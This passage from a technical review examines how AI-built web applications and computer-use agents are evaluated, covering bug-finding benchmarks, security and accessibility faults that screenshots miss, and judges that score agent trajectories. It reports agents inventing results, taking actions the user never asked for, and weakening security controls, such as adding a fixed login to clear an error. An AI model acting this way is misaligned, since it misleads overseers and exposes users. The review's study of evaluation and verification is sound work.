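| Browser scripts and screenshots | 42.6 | 41% | 36% | 12 of 23 |
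| Mouse, keyboard and screenshots | 32.9 | 31% | 25% | 14 of 23 |
| Reading the code | 35.9 | 46% | 14% | 23 of 23 |

The last three columns follow from the published figures. The two middle ones assume that the model reported no bugs in any project it passed. The published score combines finding bugs in faulty projects with reporting none in bug-free projects, which earn full marks if the tester reports nothing and zero otherwise. Code reading scores zero on all 23 bug-free projects. On the faulty projects alone, it seems to have found more of the known bugs than either method that used the application.

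Code reading produces much less trustworthy reports, though. It rejected 101 of the 102 projects, and only about one in seven of its reports matched a known bug. Some of the unmatched reports may describe real bugs that the list lacks, but Hong and colleagues attribute most of them to speculation about faults that never occur when the application runs. Code reading is therefore better for identifying possible bugs than for giving a final verdict. A tester could use it to list them and then check each one in the browser.

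A testing agent can operate an application, detect a fault, and still dismiss it. In one countdown timer from the benchmark, each cell should hold one digit but shows two, stacked on top of each other, and the fault is visible in the first screenshot. One agent counted about twice as many digits as there should be, attributed the extra ones to the cards being in the middle of a flip, and passed the timer with no bugs.

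### Planted faults and screenshot-only testers

*GUITAR-Bench*, from November 2026, can show at which point testers miss a fault. Wang and colleagues collected 3,595 bug fixes from open-source projects and reduced them to 26 typical patterns. A model then planted faults of these kinds in 20 web applications, ten real projects and ten imitations of commercial products such as Gmail. A fault counted only if the same actions produced a visible difference between the working and faulty copies and human reviewers could reproduce it, which left 95 faults.

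The testers saw only screenshots, had 300 actions per application and received no description of how it should behave. That makes the task harder than the planted-fault test in *WebRISE*, where the evaluator knew the required result of each action.

| Tester | Faulty element appeared on screen | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Opus 5.5 with simpler tools | 83.2% | 42.1% |
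| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with simpler tools | 82.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with simpler tools | 87.4% | 25.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo with simpler tools | 71.6% | 6.3% |

Every tester had most of the faulty elements on its screen at some point, so failing to explore was not the main problem. Claude Code missed 26 of the 95 faults. In five cases, it never reached the element. In 11, it saw the element but didn't perform the action that triggers the fault. In the other ten, the fault occurred on its screen and it didn't report it.

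Wang and colleagues give examples of both kinds of miss among the weaker testers. In one application, the Create button stops working once the user types in the search box. None of the six testers with simpler tools found this, mostly because they never tried the button during a search. Agents also missed faults that were visible on screen. One clicked on a contact called Alex John, landed in Taylor's conversation and typed "Hello Taylor!" Another entered 421 into a Roman numeral converter, got CDXX, which is 420, and noted that the converter worked normally.

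Whether a fault is found also depends on when it shows. Claude Code reported 33 of the 39 faults in content or layout (85%), which are visible as soon as the affected element appears, but only 36 of the 56 that require an interaction to reveal (64%). It found four of the eight faults that show only on a different screen (50%), compared with 65 of the other 87 (75%). Eight is a small sample, but none of the other testers found more than two of these.

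Adding more testers would not have helped much. The six with simpler tools together found 53 faults, fewer than the 69 that Claude Code found alone, and 18 faults were missed by all seven. Raising the limit from 300 to 500 actions improved Claude Code's result by only 3.2 percentage points.

Claude Code's 72.6% is not directly comparable with the 42.6 that Opus 4.7 scored on Hong and colleagues' projects, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model, each planted fault came from one small edit, and the percentage doesn't fall if a tester reports faults that don't exist.

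Once a tester had found a fault, repairing it was comparatively easy. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Code its own correct reports, and it fixed 67 of the 69 faults. The other two repairs were reasonable but differed from the original application. In one, Claude Code had reported that a hotel page's Reserve button did nothing. It made the button scroll to the list of rooms, but the original button opened the checkout.

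## Security and accessibility faults that leave the picture unchanged

A page can look right in every screenshot and pass every functional test but still have security and accessibility faults. Many security faults never trouble an honest user, and many accessibility faults never trouble a user who can see the screen and use a mouse. Such faults can therefore go unnoticed for longer than a Reserve button that does nothing.

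Variant D of the basket, for example, uses `innerHTML` in a way that leaves the shop open to script injection (cross-site scripting). Code hidden in a customer's note would have the same access as the shop's own scripts, so it could read the page or send requests as whoever opened it.

An ordinary note looks the same in variant D as in the reference. But if a tester types the harmless markup `<b>gift</b>`, the reference shows the tags as typed, while variant D shows the word in bold. A screenshot can record that difference only after the tester has typed something an ordinary customer wouldn't. Bold text doesn't prove that a page is unsafe, because some sites allow formatting and filter out any code that could run.

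### Access control, keys and outside scripts

Access control determines which records and functions each user can reach. Suppose a shop displays order 1041 at an address that ends in that number. If the server doesn't check that the person asking owns the order, anyone who enters the number can see it. The owner sees the same page whether or not the server makes this check, so to expose the fault, a tester has to log in as a second customer and ask for the first customer's order.

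*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) gives examples from vibe-coded applications, which people build by prompting coding agents. One login function looked up the user's email address but never checked the password, and the code contained a comment to add the check later. A user who types the right password sees a normal login with or without the check. In another application, an agent added a key check to a new part of the server but left 11 existing functions unprotected.

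An API key works like a password that lets a program use an outside service, often a paid one. If the key is in code that the browser downloads, any visitor can find it with the browser's built-in tools and run up charges on the owner's account. The key doesn't appear on the page, and the service returns the same answer as it would if the server kept the key private. In one of Deng and colleagues' cases, the agent followed the project's written instructions to disguise an OpenAI key with a simple letter-shifting cipher and publish it with the code.

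Pages often load scripts from other companies' servers to count visitors or draw charts, for example. The browser normally gives these scripts the same access as the page's own scripts. An attacker who took over one of those servers could change a chart script to copy what visitors type while still drawing the chart correctly, so the screenshot wouldn't change.

Software packages carry a similar risk. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and publish harmful code under it. A search found no measurement of how often generated pages load untrustworthy outside scripts.

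A tester can find script injection and missing access control by trying the right action and watching the screen. Exposed keys and harmful third-party scripts may never have a visible effect, so finding them requires access to the code or a record of the page's network traffic.

### Security faults that reach the screen

Some security faults are visible on screen. When a program fails, it may print a stack trace, a list of the functions it was running, often with file names and line numbers. An attacker can use this to learn how the application works. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that this fault recurs in code that Claude Opus 4.5 writes for uploading files and saving records. A screenshot judge could recognise a stack trace, but only if somebody had triggered the error before taking the screenshot.

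Another visible sign is an administrator's control, such as a "Delete user" button, on an ordinary customer's screen. A judge can recognize it only if told whose account is shown. Even then, the button is unreliable evidence, because the server may reject the customer's request. The server may also accept the request from a customer whose page has no button, so hiding the button would correct the picture without fixing the access control.

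### An audit of 200 deployed applications

Deng and colleagues' study, first published in June 2026, measured how common these faults are. The researchers searched GitHub for traces of two tools, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept projects in which AI had made the first commit (the first saved version) and had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, including 8,695 web applications. Of the web applications, 984 had a working public address, and the researchers drew 200 of these at random.

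Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and removing faults that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each fault and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which reduced the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed each remaining case and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

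At least one vulnerability turned up in 182 of the 200 applications (91.0%). The reviewers rated 65.8% of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. These were the five most common types:

| Type | Vulnerabilities | Applications affected | Located in front-end code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64.0% | 23% |
| Injection, including scripts and database commands | 199 | 54.0% | 48% |
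| Authentication failures, such as an unchecked password | 176 | 51.5% | 45% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5% | 41% |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5% | 18% |
| All types, including five others | 1,186 | 91.0% | 36% |

The last column matters for judges that receive a page's front-end code along with its picture, because 64% of the vulnerabilities were in server code or configuration. A judge needs the whole project to find those.

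More than half of the vulnerabilities (658) came from leaving out a safeguard that the user hadn't asked for, such as escaping text before displaying it. Deng and colleagues note that such omissions often don't change what the application visibly does.

Another 100 arose when an agent fixed a visible problem by weakening a security control. One agent responded to a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password. A judge comparing screenshots from before and after that change would see an improvement, because the error was gone.

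The 91% figure describes open-source projects from two tools, and private commercial applications may differ. The study also didn't audit any human-written applications for comparison, so it can't show whether using AI made these applications less secure. It probably didn't miss a large share of the faults, because two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the reports and found nothing new.

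### Six applications, with and without a request for security

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, August 2026) tested whether asking for security in the prompt helps. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote six applications, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. It wrote each one twice, first from a prompt that described only the functions, and again from a prompt that added a section of general security requirements, which was the same for all six.

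Both versions of each application offered the specified functions, so a test of ordinary use would have had little reason to prefer either. The security results were very different:

| | Functions only | With security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed findings | 51 | 24 |
| Critical | 2 | 0 |
| High | 11 | 0 |

The worst fault was in a task manager, which signed its login tokens with a secret written in the code. Anyone who knew the secret could forge a token and take over any account. Only manual testing established this. An automated scanner's most serious alert, for a database injection, was false.

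Andročec used four methods, and each has different blind spots:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Findings it contributed to | Found by no other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, which reads the source code | Secrets in the code, unsafe functions, debug settings | Behaviour when the program runs, and protections elsewhere | 38 | 28 |
| Dependency scan, which checks the list of packages | Packages with known vulnerabilities | Faults in the application's own code | 0 | 0 |
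| Dynamic scan, which probes the running application | Missing security settings, unsafe responses to test input | Pages it can't reach, and rules about who should see what | 33 | 24 |
| Manual testing | Access to other people's records, altered prices, forged logins | Anything the tester doesn't think of | 16 | 11 |

Only 12 of the 75 confirmed findings came from more than one method. For variant D, static analysis could flag the use of `innerHTML`, though it might also flag harmless uses, such as inserting fixed text. A dynamic scan could find the fault if it reached the note field and submitted suitable test input. A dependency scan would find nothing, since the basket uses no packages. A human reviewer could find the fault by reading the line of code or typing the bold tags. None of these methods depends on how the finished page looks.

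The sample is small, with one model, one attempt at each version and one person classifying the findings. The version with security requirements had fewer findings in all six pairs, which would happen about one time in 64, ignoring ties, if the extra section made no difference. But one person's classifications can be biased, and the result may not apply to other models or prompts.

Deng and colleagues provide some support from a larger experiment. They recreated the situations in which 70 of their vulnerabilities had arisen and had agents repeat the tasks, three times under each of eight conditions:

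| Condition | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, short prompt | 25.7% |
| Same, with a request for production-ready code | 11.0% |
| Same, with a set of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| Same, with a request to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Same, with detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, short prompt | 26.2% |

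In 22% of the task-condition combinations, the three identical runs didn't all have the same outcome, so a single attempt is weak evidence about a model's security. Across all conditions, the vulnerability returned in 434 runs, including 90 in which the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk.

### Safety checks beside visual scores

*WebRISE*, which tests generated pages against planned states, also checks their safety and robustness. Its results can be set beside the same 14 models' average scores for appearance:

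| Model | Visual quality | Safety and robustness checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6 | 41.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.6 | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.7 | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0 | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 76.1 | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 24.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.5 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5 | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.6 | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.0 | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9 | 30.0% |
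| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.2 | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 69.0 | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 28.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 tie on appearance but are 13 points apart on the checks. Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.31, and it falls to about −0.06 without GPT-5.5. The attractiveness of a model's pages is therefore a very poor predictor of how many checks they pass.

The pass rates don't measure how many pages an attacker could exploit. A quarter of the checks on GPT-5.5's pages test whether text fields have limits such as a maximum length, and the pages passed only 2.9% of those. Without this type of check, GPT-5.5's overall pass rate would be about 54%.

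Other checks matter little for the pages tested. None of GPT-5.5's 191 sensitive forms had a CSRF token, a secret value that helps a server reject requests forged by another site, but *WebRISE*'s pages have no server to check one. The same omission could be serious in a real online shop.

The checks for unsafe rendering, meaning dangerous ways of writing content onto a page, are closest to variant D. GPT-5.5's pages passed 2.5% of these 437 checks. Some of the failures may be harmless, since the danger depends on where the content comes from.

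### Predicting hidden faults from visible features

In a February 2026 study, Kordonsky and colleagues found that a picture can still give some information about security. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so an application's visible functions can suggest which faults it contains. For each of six models, the researchers scanned a set of generated applications and built a table linking visible features, such as a login form or a checkout, to the vulnerabilities that recurred with them. The table for Claude Opus 4.5 links a checkout to unsafe database queries and no limit on repeated requests.

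The researchers then used the tables on applications they had held back. The scanner CodeQL found at least one predicted type of fault in 69.4% of the applications, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. Individual predictions were most precise for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 54.4% of those matched a scanner finding. The scanners also made mistakes, and a manual check confirmed 82% of a sample of CodeQL's findings.

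These predictions could help a tester decide what to examine first, but they can't show whether a particular checkout is safe. The table would give the same prediction for two checkouts written by Claude Opus 4.5 even if only one contained an unsafe database query.

### Whether screenshot judges have faced security tests

A search of research papers found no study that tests screenshot judges directly on security faults. The conclusion that they miss such faults is inferred from what a screenshot contains, as it is for variant C's dead button.

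Tests of such judges use visible faults. *GUITestScape* (2026) tells its screenshot inspector to report only visible defects, such as broken images, garbled text and overlapping elements. *ScreenProof* (2026) tests judges on style and layout faults. *WebCraftBench* tells its appearance judge not to infer failures in behaviour it hasn't observed.

Benchmarks often leave out security. *WebCoderBench* (2026) scores six general qualities, including accessibility and maintainability, but has no separate score for security. *WebRISE* compares itself with six other benchmarks and lists itself as the only one with safety checks.

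Giving the judge the code could help it catch these faults. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) has its judge score the code separately from the picture, so that it can consider functions that aren't visible, such as pop-ups. This would also let a judge see the `innerHTML` line in variant D, but the paper's results don't show how reliably it would recognise the danger.

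### Accessibility

An accessible page works for people with disabilities, including those who use a keyboard instead of a mouse or a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud. The reference basket has an accessibility fault of its own. Its quantity box has no label, so a screen reader can announce a number field containing 2 but not what the number means. One added attribute fixes this:

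```html
<input id="qty" type="number" min="1" value="2" aria-label="Quantity">
```

The picture doesn't change, because `aria-label` supplies a name only to assistive software.

Keyboard access can fail just as invisibly. Suppose a model replaces the Remove button with a `div` element, styles it to look identical and attaches the same function:

```html
<div id="remove" class="button">Remove</div>
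```

When the control that removes a product is a plain `div`, a mouse click still works, so an execution check that uses the mouse passes. But the Tab key skips the `div`, so someone who relies on the keyboard can't remove anything. A tester can find this fault by using only the keyboard.

In November 2026, Huq, Haider and colleagues measured how common accessibility faults are in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*. Three coding agents, running four models, produced 90 websites: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals with charts. Scripts used each site's functions while three automated checkers examined the pages. Every site had violations, and the average site had about 80 faulty elements.

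The most common faults are listed below. The last column is inferred from what each fault changes.

| Fault | Sites affected, out of 90 | Usually visible in a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Too little contrast between text and background | 90 | Yes |
| Control without a proper name or role for assistive software | 58 | No |
| Structure or relationships missing from the code | 37 | No |
| Visible label differs from the name in the code | 36 | No |
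| Language of the page not declared | 29 | No |
| Content that a keyboard can't operate | 22 | No |
| Image or chart without a text alternative | 21 | No |
| Control too small or too close to another | 13 | Yes |
| No way to skip repeated content | 11 | No |

On an average site, about 63 of the 80 faulty elements had low contrast, which a picture can show but a judge may still overlook. In *ScreenProof*'s published examples, two judges found a low-contrast fault and none found a button that was too small to tap, but single examples don't give a detection rate.

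Huq and colleagues' counts for each type of site imply that at least 76 of the 90 sites had an accessibility fault that a screenshot doesn't normally show. Functional tests wouldn't have caught these faults either. Eighty sites had a perfect score for function, and at least 66 of them had such a fault.

One catalogue had a button labelled "EpochHistory, in context" whose name in the code was "Go to course catalog". A person using voice control would say the visible words, which don't match the name the software uses.

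Three blind testers confirmed that the faults affect real use. Each tried three of these sites and reported between two and ten problems per site. On the travel journal, the checkers flagged 25 elements but the testers reported only two or three problems, probably because many of the flagged elements had low contrast, which makes no difference to a blind user.

*AccessGuru* (2025) points out that automated checkers can confirm that an image has alternative text but not that the text describes the image. A product photo labelled "image1" would pass. A multimodal judge could catch this if it received both the image and its text. *WebAccessVL* (2026), a system for repairing accessibility violations, similarly treats missing alternative text, but not missing headings, as a problem that requires visual information to fix.

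Huq and colleagues also gave the agents instructions for checking accessibility and had them rebuild 24 of the sites. The average accessibility score, which reflects both the share of faulty elements and the range of rules broken, rose from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100, but the average function score fell from 97.4 to 78.4. Some agents also added hidden names that didn't match the visible labels, which created new problems for people who use voice control. A narrower set of instructions, with scripts for checking contrast, raised the accessibility score to 92.6 and lowered the function score only to 94.3. Judged by accessibility scores alone, the two sets of instructions would seem about equally good, even though the general one broke far more of the sites' functions.

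## Judging agents by their screenshots

Models also act as agents that operate websites and applications for people, for example to book a table or change a setting. Developers need to know whether an agent finished its task so they can rank agents and reward them in training. The usual evidence is a trajectory, the record of the agent's actions and the screens it saw. A judge may receive only the last screen, all the screens or a selection, and some judges also inspect the live system's files and records.

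AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 1,302 trajectories by agents running on four models, with experts' verdicts on each. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model judge exceeded 70% precision on it, so at least three in ten of the trajectories a judge accepted had failed. Human experts agreed with one another 89.3% of the time.

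Even the experts' verdicts are open to dispute. An expert on Rosset and colleagues' team reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successful and rejected eight under the team's own guidelines. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

### Last screen, many screens or the live system

In February 2026, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, compared judges that receive different evidence about the same runs. UI-TARS-1.5 attempted 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real applications. Every judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people provided the reference verdicts. These counts follow from the published percentages:

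| Evidence | Runs accepted | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 79 | 25 | 48 |
| Last screenshot and list of actions | 77 | 18 | 46 |
| Last 15 screenshots | 111 | 26 | 22 |
| Last 15 screenshots and list of actions | 111 | 28 | 25 |
| Screenshots, actions and the live system | 113 | 13 | 11 |

Giving the judge 15 screenshots instead of one cut false fails by more than half but did not reduce false passes. The extra screenshots evidently helped the judge recognise correct work whose result was no longer on the last screen. Only access to the live system greatly reduced both kinds of error.

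The human verdicts depend partly on the judges. The number of runs that people counted as successful varies from 102 to 111 depending on the judge, so people probably rechecked only the runs on which a judge and OSWorld's test script disagreed. They would then miss any error that the judge and the script shared.

VAGEN, the judge in the last row, starts with the evidence that is easiest to check, which is the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If the answer is clear, it gives a verdict. Otherwise it retrieves earlier screenshots, and if those are not enough, it runs commands or operates the applications itself. For example, to check whether an agent bought a book, VAGEN can open the shop's order page.

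Operating the applications contributed more to VAGEN's agreement with OSWorld's scripts than running commands did. Agreement fell from 85.0% to 80.9% without mouse and keyboard control, but only to 84.5% without commands and Python code.

More accurate verdicts also worked better as training rewards. Cui and colleagues compared several judges as sources of reward for training UI-TARS-1.5. The model's success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with the next best judge.

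### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues took a different approach in April 2026. Their Universal Verifier works only from the trajectory, but it chooses screenshots separately for each thing it has to check:

1. **Write a rubric.** A model lists the criteria for success from the task alone. It doesn't see the trajectory at this stage, because earlier versions that did tended to write criteria the agent had already met.
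2. **Score the screenshots.** A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
3. **Select the evidence.** The verifier keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, typically up to five, and a model extracts what they show.
4. **Correct the rubric.** Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the verifier drops whichever criterion doesn't apply.
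5. **Score the criteria twice.** The model first uses only the agent's text and actions, and then adds the screenshots. A discrepancy can reveal an invented claim, and the screenshots take precedence.
6. **Look for side effects.** A separate check searches for actions the user didn't ask for, such as adding a warranty to an order.
7. **Judge the outcome.** The model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
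8. **Diagnose any failure.** The model records what went wrong and at which step.

The verifier gives separate scores for the process and the outcome. The process score covers how well the agent worked in the circumstances:

process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

Suppose an agent has to order three blue mugs and can earn three process points for finding the product, three for the quantity and four for placing the order. The shop requires a password that the agent doesn't have, and the agent reports this. It gets 10 out of 10 for process, but the outcome is a failure because no mugs were ordered. If it had ordered two mugs instead, it could have scored 7 out of 10 for process, and the outcome would still be a failure.

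The second scoring pass can catch small fabrications. One agent had to find performance results for an image-captioning model. It reported an improvement of 6.2%, but the page on its screen showed 2.8%.

This procedure takes many model calls. A typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier judges. The first comes from WebVoyager, the project whose agent WebGen-Bench uses to test websites. It receives up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. The second, WebJudge, receives the list of actions and at most five screenshots that a model selects as relevant to the task as a whole, but not the final answer.

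The table covers 140 runs that the researchers also used to design their verifier, and 106 runs that outside annotators labelled. The percentages are shares of all failed runs or of all successful runs. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Model | False passes, design runs | False fails, design runs | Successes accepted, outside runs | Failures accepted, outside runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
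| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 15 of 17 | 53 of 89 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 14 of 17 | 25 of 89 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 15 of 17 | 36 of 89 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 12 of 17 | 23 of 89 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | about 12 of 17 | about 7 of 89 |

In its headline result, the paper compares the Universal Verifier's false-pass rate, which is near zero, with rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge. This comparison overstates the benefit of the new procedure because the older judges ran on older models. With GPT-5.2, their false-pass rates on the design runs fall to 10% and 7%, though they reject more sound work. On the outside runs, which are a fairer test, the Universal Verifier accepted about as many successes as WebJudge with the same model, but less than a third as many failures.

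A verifier with a low false-pass rate can still be wrong about many of the runs it accepts. Only 17 of the outside runs succeeded, so the verifier's seven or so false passes made up more than a third of the runs it accepted, giving it a precision of about 62%. That is below the 70% ceiling on AgentRewardBench, which had a different mix of runs.

The verifier can also be too strict. When annotators first judged the outside runs without seeing its verdicts, it had rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. They then read its reasons and changed 34 of their verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, which lowered that rate to 35%. Some of these changes corrected oversights, but in others the annotators may have deferred to the verifier. The table's false-fail rate of 31% is close to the 35%, so its labels probably include these changes, which would favour the Universal Verifier.

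### Why WebVoyager's judge had looked reliable

In the original test of WebVoyager's judge, its verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70. This was as high as the agreement between people.

The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%, so the test must have had a fairly even mix of successes and failures. If nearly every run had succeeded, a high agreement rate could have hidden many false passes. With this mix, even if all 44 disagreements had been false passes, the judge would have accepted at most about a third of the failed runs, which is clearly better than its false-pass rates of 45% and 60% in the later tests.

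The more likely explanation is that the later tests used different agents, tasks and standards. The judge receives the agent's final answer, so it can do well when agents report accurately and badly when they invent results. Rosset and colleagues tested the judge on Fara-7B, a small agent, and told annotators to treat invented results as failures. People can also miss the same details as a judge, so the two can agree and both be wrong.

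The difference greatly affects published success rates. On WebVoyager's own tasks, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to WebVoyager's judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier rejects some successful runs, and correcting for the error rates in the table gives a true rate of roughly 50% to 55%.

### Small departures in long recordings

In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on longer tasks. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar requests on a computer, with a median of 121 steps. The researchers then swapped the requests within each pair, so that each recording showed competent work that didn't quite fulfil its new request. In one example, the request calls for a triangle in a logo, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, then colours and exports it as instructed.

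A judge could receive the whole record at once or use tools to look through it. These are some of the results on the 528 hardest cases:

| Judge | How it received the record | Sound work accepted | Faulty work rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
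| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Letting a judge choose its own screenshots helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, made little difference to Gemini and made Qwen worse. The Universal Verifier's fixed procedure for selecting evidence may therefore matter more for weaker models, though nobody has tested it on these recordings.

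Side effects were especially hard to identify. In one case, the recording shows a project update going to a company-wide channel, which was not part of the request. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the work, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

### When the deciding fact is off the screen

Better selection can't help if no screenshot contains the deciding fact, as in the earlier task of changing what Chrome opens at launch. In *Screenshots Are Not State*, Abrich (2026) works out what this means for any judge that receives a single screenshot.

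Suppose that the visible part of the screen gives no clue to whether the task succeeded. The judge's decision is then independent of the truth, so the two probabilities multiply:

P(judge accepts and task failed) = P(judge accepts) × P(task failed)

If the judge accepts 80% of such screens and 30% of the tasks failed, false passes make up 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of all runs. The expected results for 100 runs are:

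| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 56 | 24 |
| Judge rejects | 14 | 6 |

The judge accepts 80% of the failures and 80% of the successes, so its verdict carries no information about whether a run succeeded. Making the judge stricter doesn't make its acceptances more reliable. If it accepted only 10% of the screens, false passes would fall to 3% of all runs, but 30% of the accepted runs would still be failures. It can avoid false passes only by rejecting every run or by using evidence from another source.

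Like the argument from identical first screens, this result applies to any judge, human or model, but only when the screen contains no clue. An agent that forgets to save a file may also have made visible mistakes, and another screenshot may show what the final one doesn't.

Abrich also tested a small visual model on the last screenshots of 120 desktop runs by Claude Opus 4.5. It rejected 20 of the 57 failed runs and 24 of the 63 successful ones, a slightly higher rate for the successful runs. A larger model would probably have done better, so this test can't show how much of the error came from the model and how much from information missing in the screenshot. A later version, given both the first and last screenshots, did much better on four applications it hadn't trained on, but still missed about half the failures.

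Abrich runs the company that develops CommitJIT, the tool tested in the paper, and sells services based on it. CommitJIT checks an agent's work whenever the agent saves or submits something, for example by reopening the saved record. With business software, it reduced failed runs reported as successes from 5 of 16 to none, while verified successes rose from 11 to 13. On 12 medical tasks, it reduced false reports of success from 11 to none, but only because it did not confirm any of the results.

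The paper's revision also shows how a weak comparison can make a tool look better than it is. The original version, from November 2026, reported that agents without CommitJIT often created duplicate records after a crash. Abrich withdrew that claim in the December revision. The agents in the comparison had received only the page's buttons, fields and links, so they often couldn't see the record they had already saved. Once they could read the page's text, they created no duplicates in 32 runs.

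### What reading the live system adds

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that can inspect the machine after an agent finishes. The judge first explores the application to learn where the application stores its data, then writes a rubric and looks for evidence on each requirement. A file, a database record or a saved setting can confirm that a requirement was met, but the agent's own statement that it finished can't. Rejecting a requirement takes two separate checks. If the evidence is insufficient, the judge gives no verdict, which the researchers count as a rejection.

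The table shows the share of failed runs that three kinds of judge accepted, all using Gemini 3 Flash:

| Tasks | Last screenshot | Test script written by a model | VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld desktop | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA didn't achieve this simply by rejecting more runs. It accepted 88% of the successful phone runs, compared with 70% for the last-screenshot judge. On the other two sets, the two accepted about the same share of successful runs.

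The scripts also had access to the machine, but their false-pass rates were close to those of the screenshot judge. The model wrote them without exploring the application first, so they could check the wrong stored data.

In one phone task, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three. The screenshot judge and the script both accepted the run. VeriCUA rejected it after finding three new clips in the phone's storage.

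A further experiment isolates the effect of reading stored data. On 74 phone runs, VeriCUA accepted 19 of the 33 successes when it could use only the screen, and 29 when it could also read files and databases. It accepted 3 of the 41 failures either way. Here, stored data mainly helped VeriCUA confirm successes that it couldn't confirm from the screen.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without tools on 516 trajectories of web searches, file and database work, and office software. For the office and data tasks, the researchers restored the environment to the state the agent left it in. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini gained most on presentations (31 points) and least on databases (2 points).

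As a baseline for these scores, a judge that accepted every run would have an F1 score of 67 if half the runs in a set succeeded. Several models scored lower than that without tools. A stronger model can partly make up for a lack of tools, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them.

### When the test script is wrong

OSWorld checks each task with a script that inspects the files or settings the agent leaves behind. These scripts sometimes give wrong results, though many papers treat them as the truth.

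In Cui and colleagues' data, VAGEN accepted 113 of the runs by UI-TARS-1.5. The scripts accepted 70 of those and people accepted 100, so the scripts must have wrongly rejected at least 30 runs that people had judged successful, or 8% of all the tasks. UI-TARS-1.5's official success rate was 22.4%, but it was about 31% according to the human verdicts used to score VAGEN.

Like scripts that test web pages, OSWorld's can reject an agent that reached a valid result in a different way.

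Script errors also affect judges' measured false-pass rates. VeriCUA accepted 28 OSWorld runs that the official scripts rejected, and Sun and colleagues found that the scripts were wrong about roughly 18 of them. Correcting those labels would lower VeriCUA's false-pass rate from 13.9% to about 5%. The other judges' rates might fall too, since they may have accepted some of the same runs.

### When the agent's view is wrong

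A trajectory can also mislead a judge because the agent had wrong information about what was on the screen. The software that captures the screen for the agent, carries out its clicks and reports the results can make an error at any of these steps.

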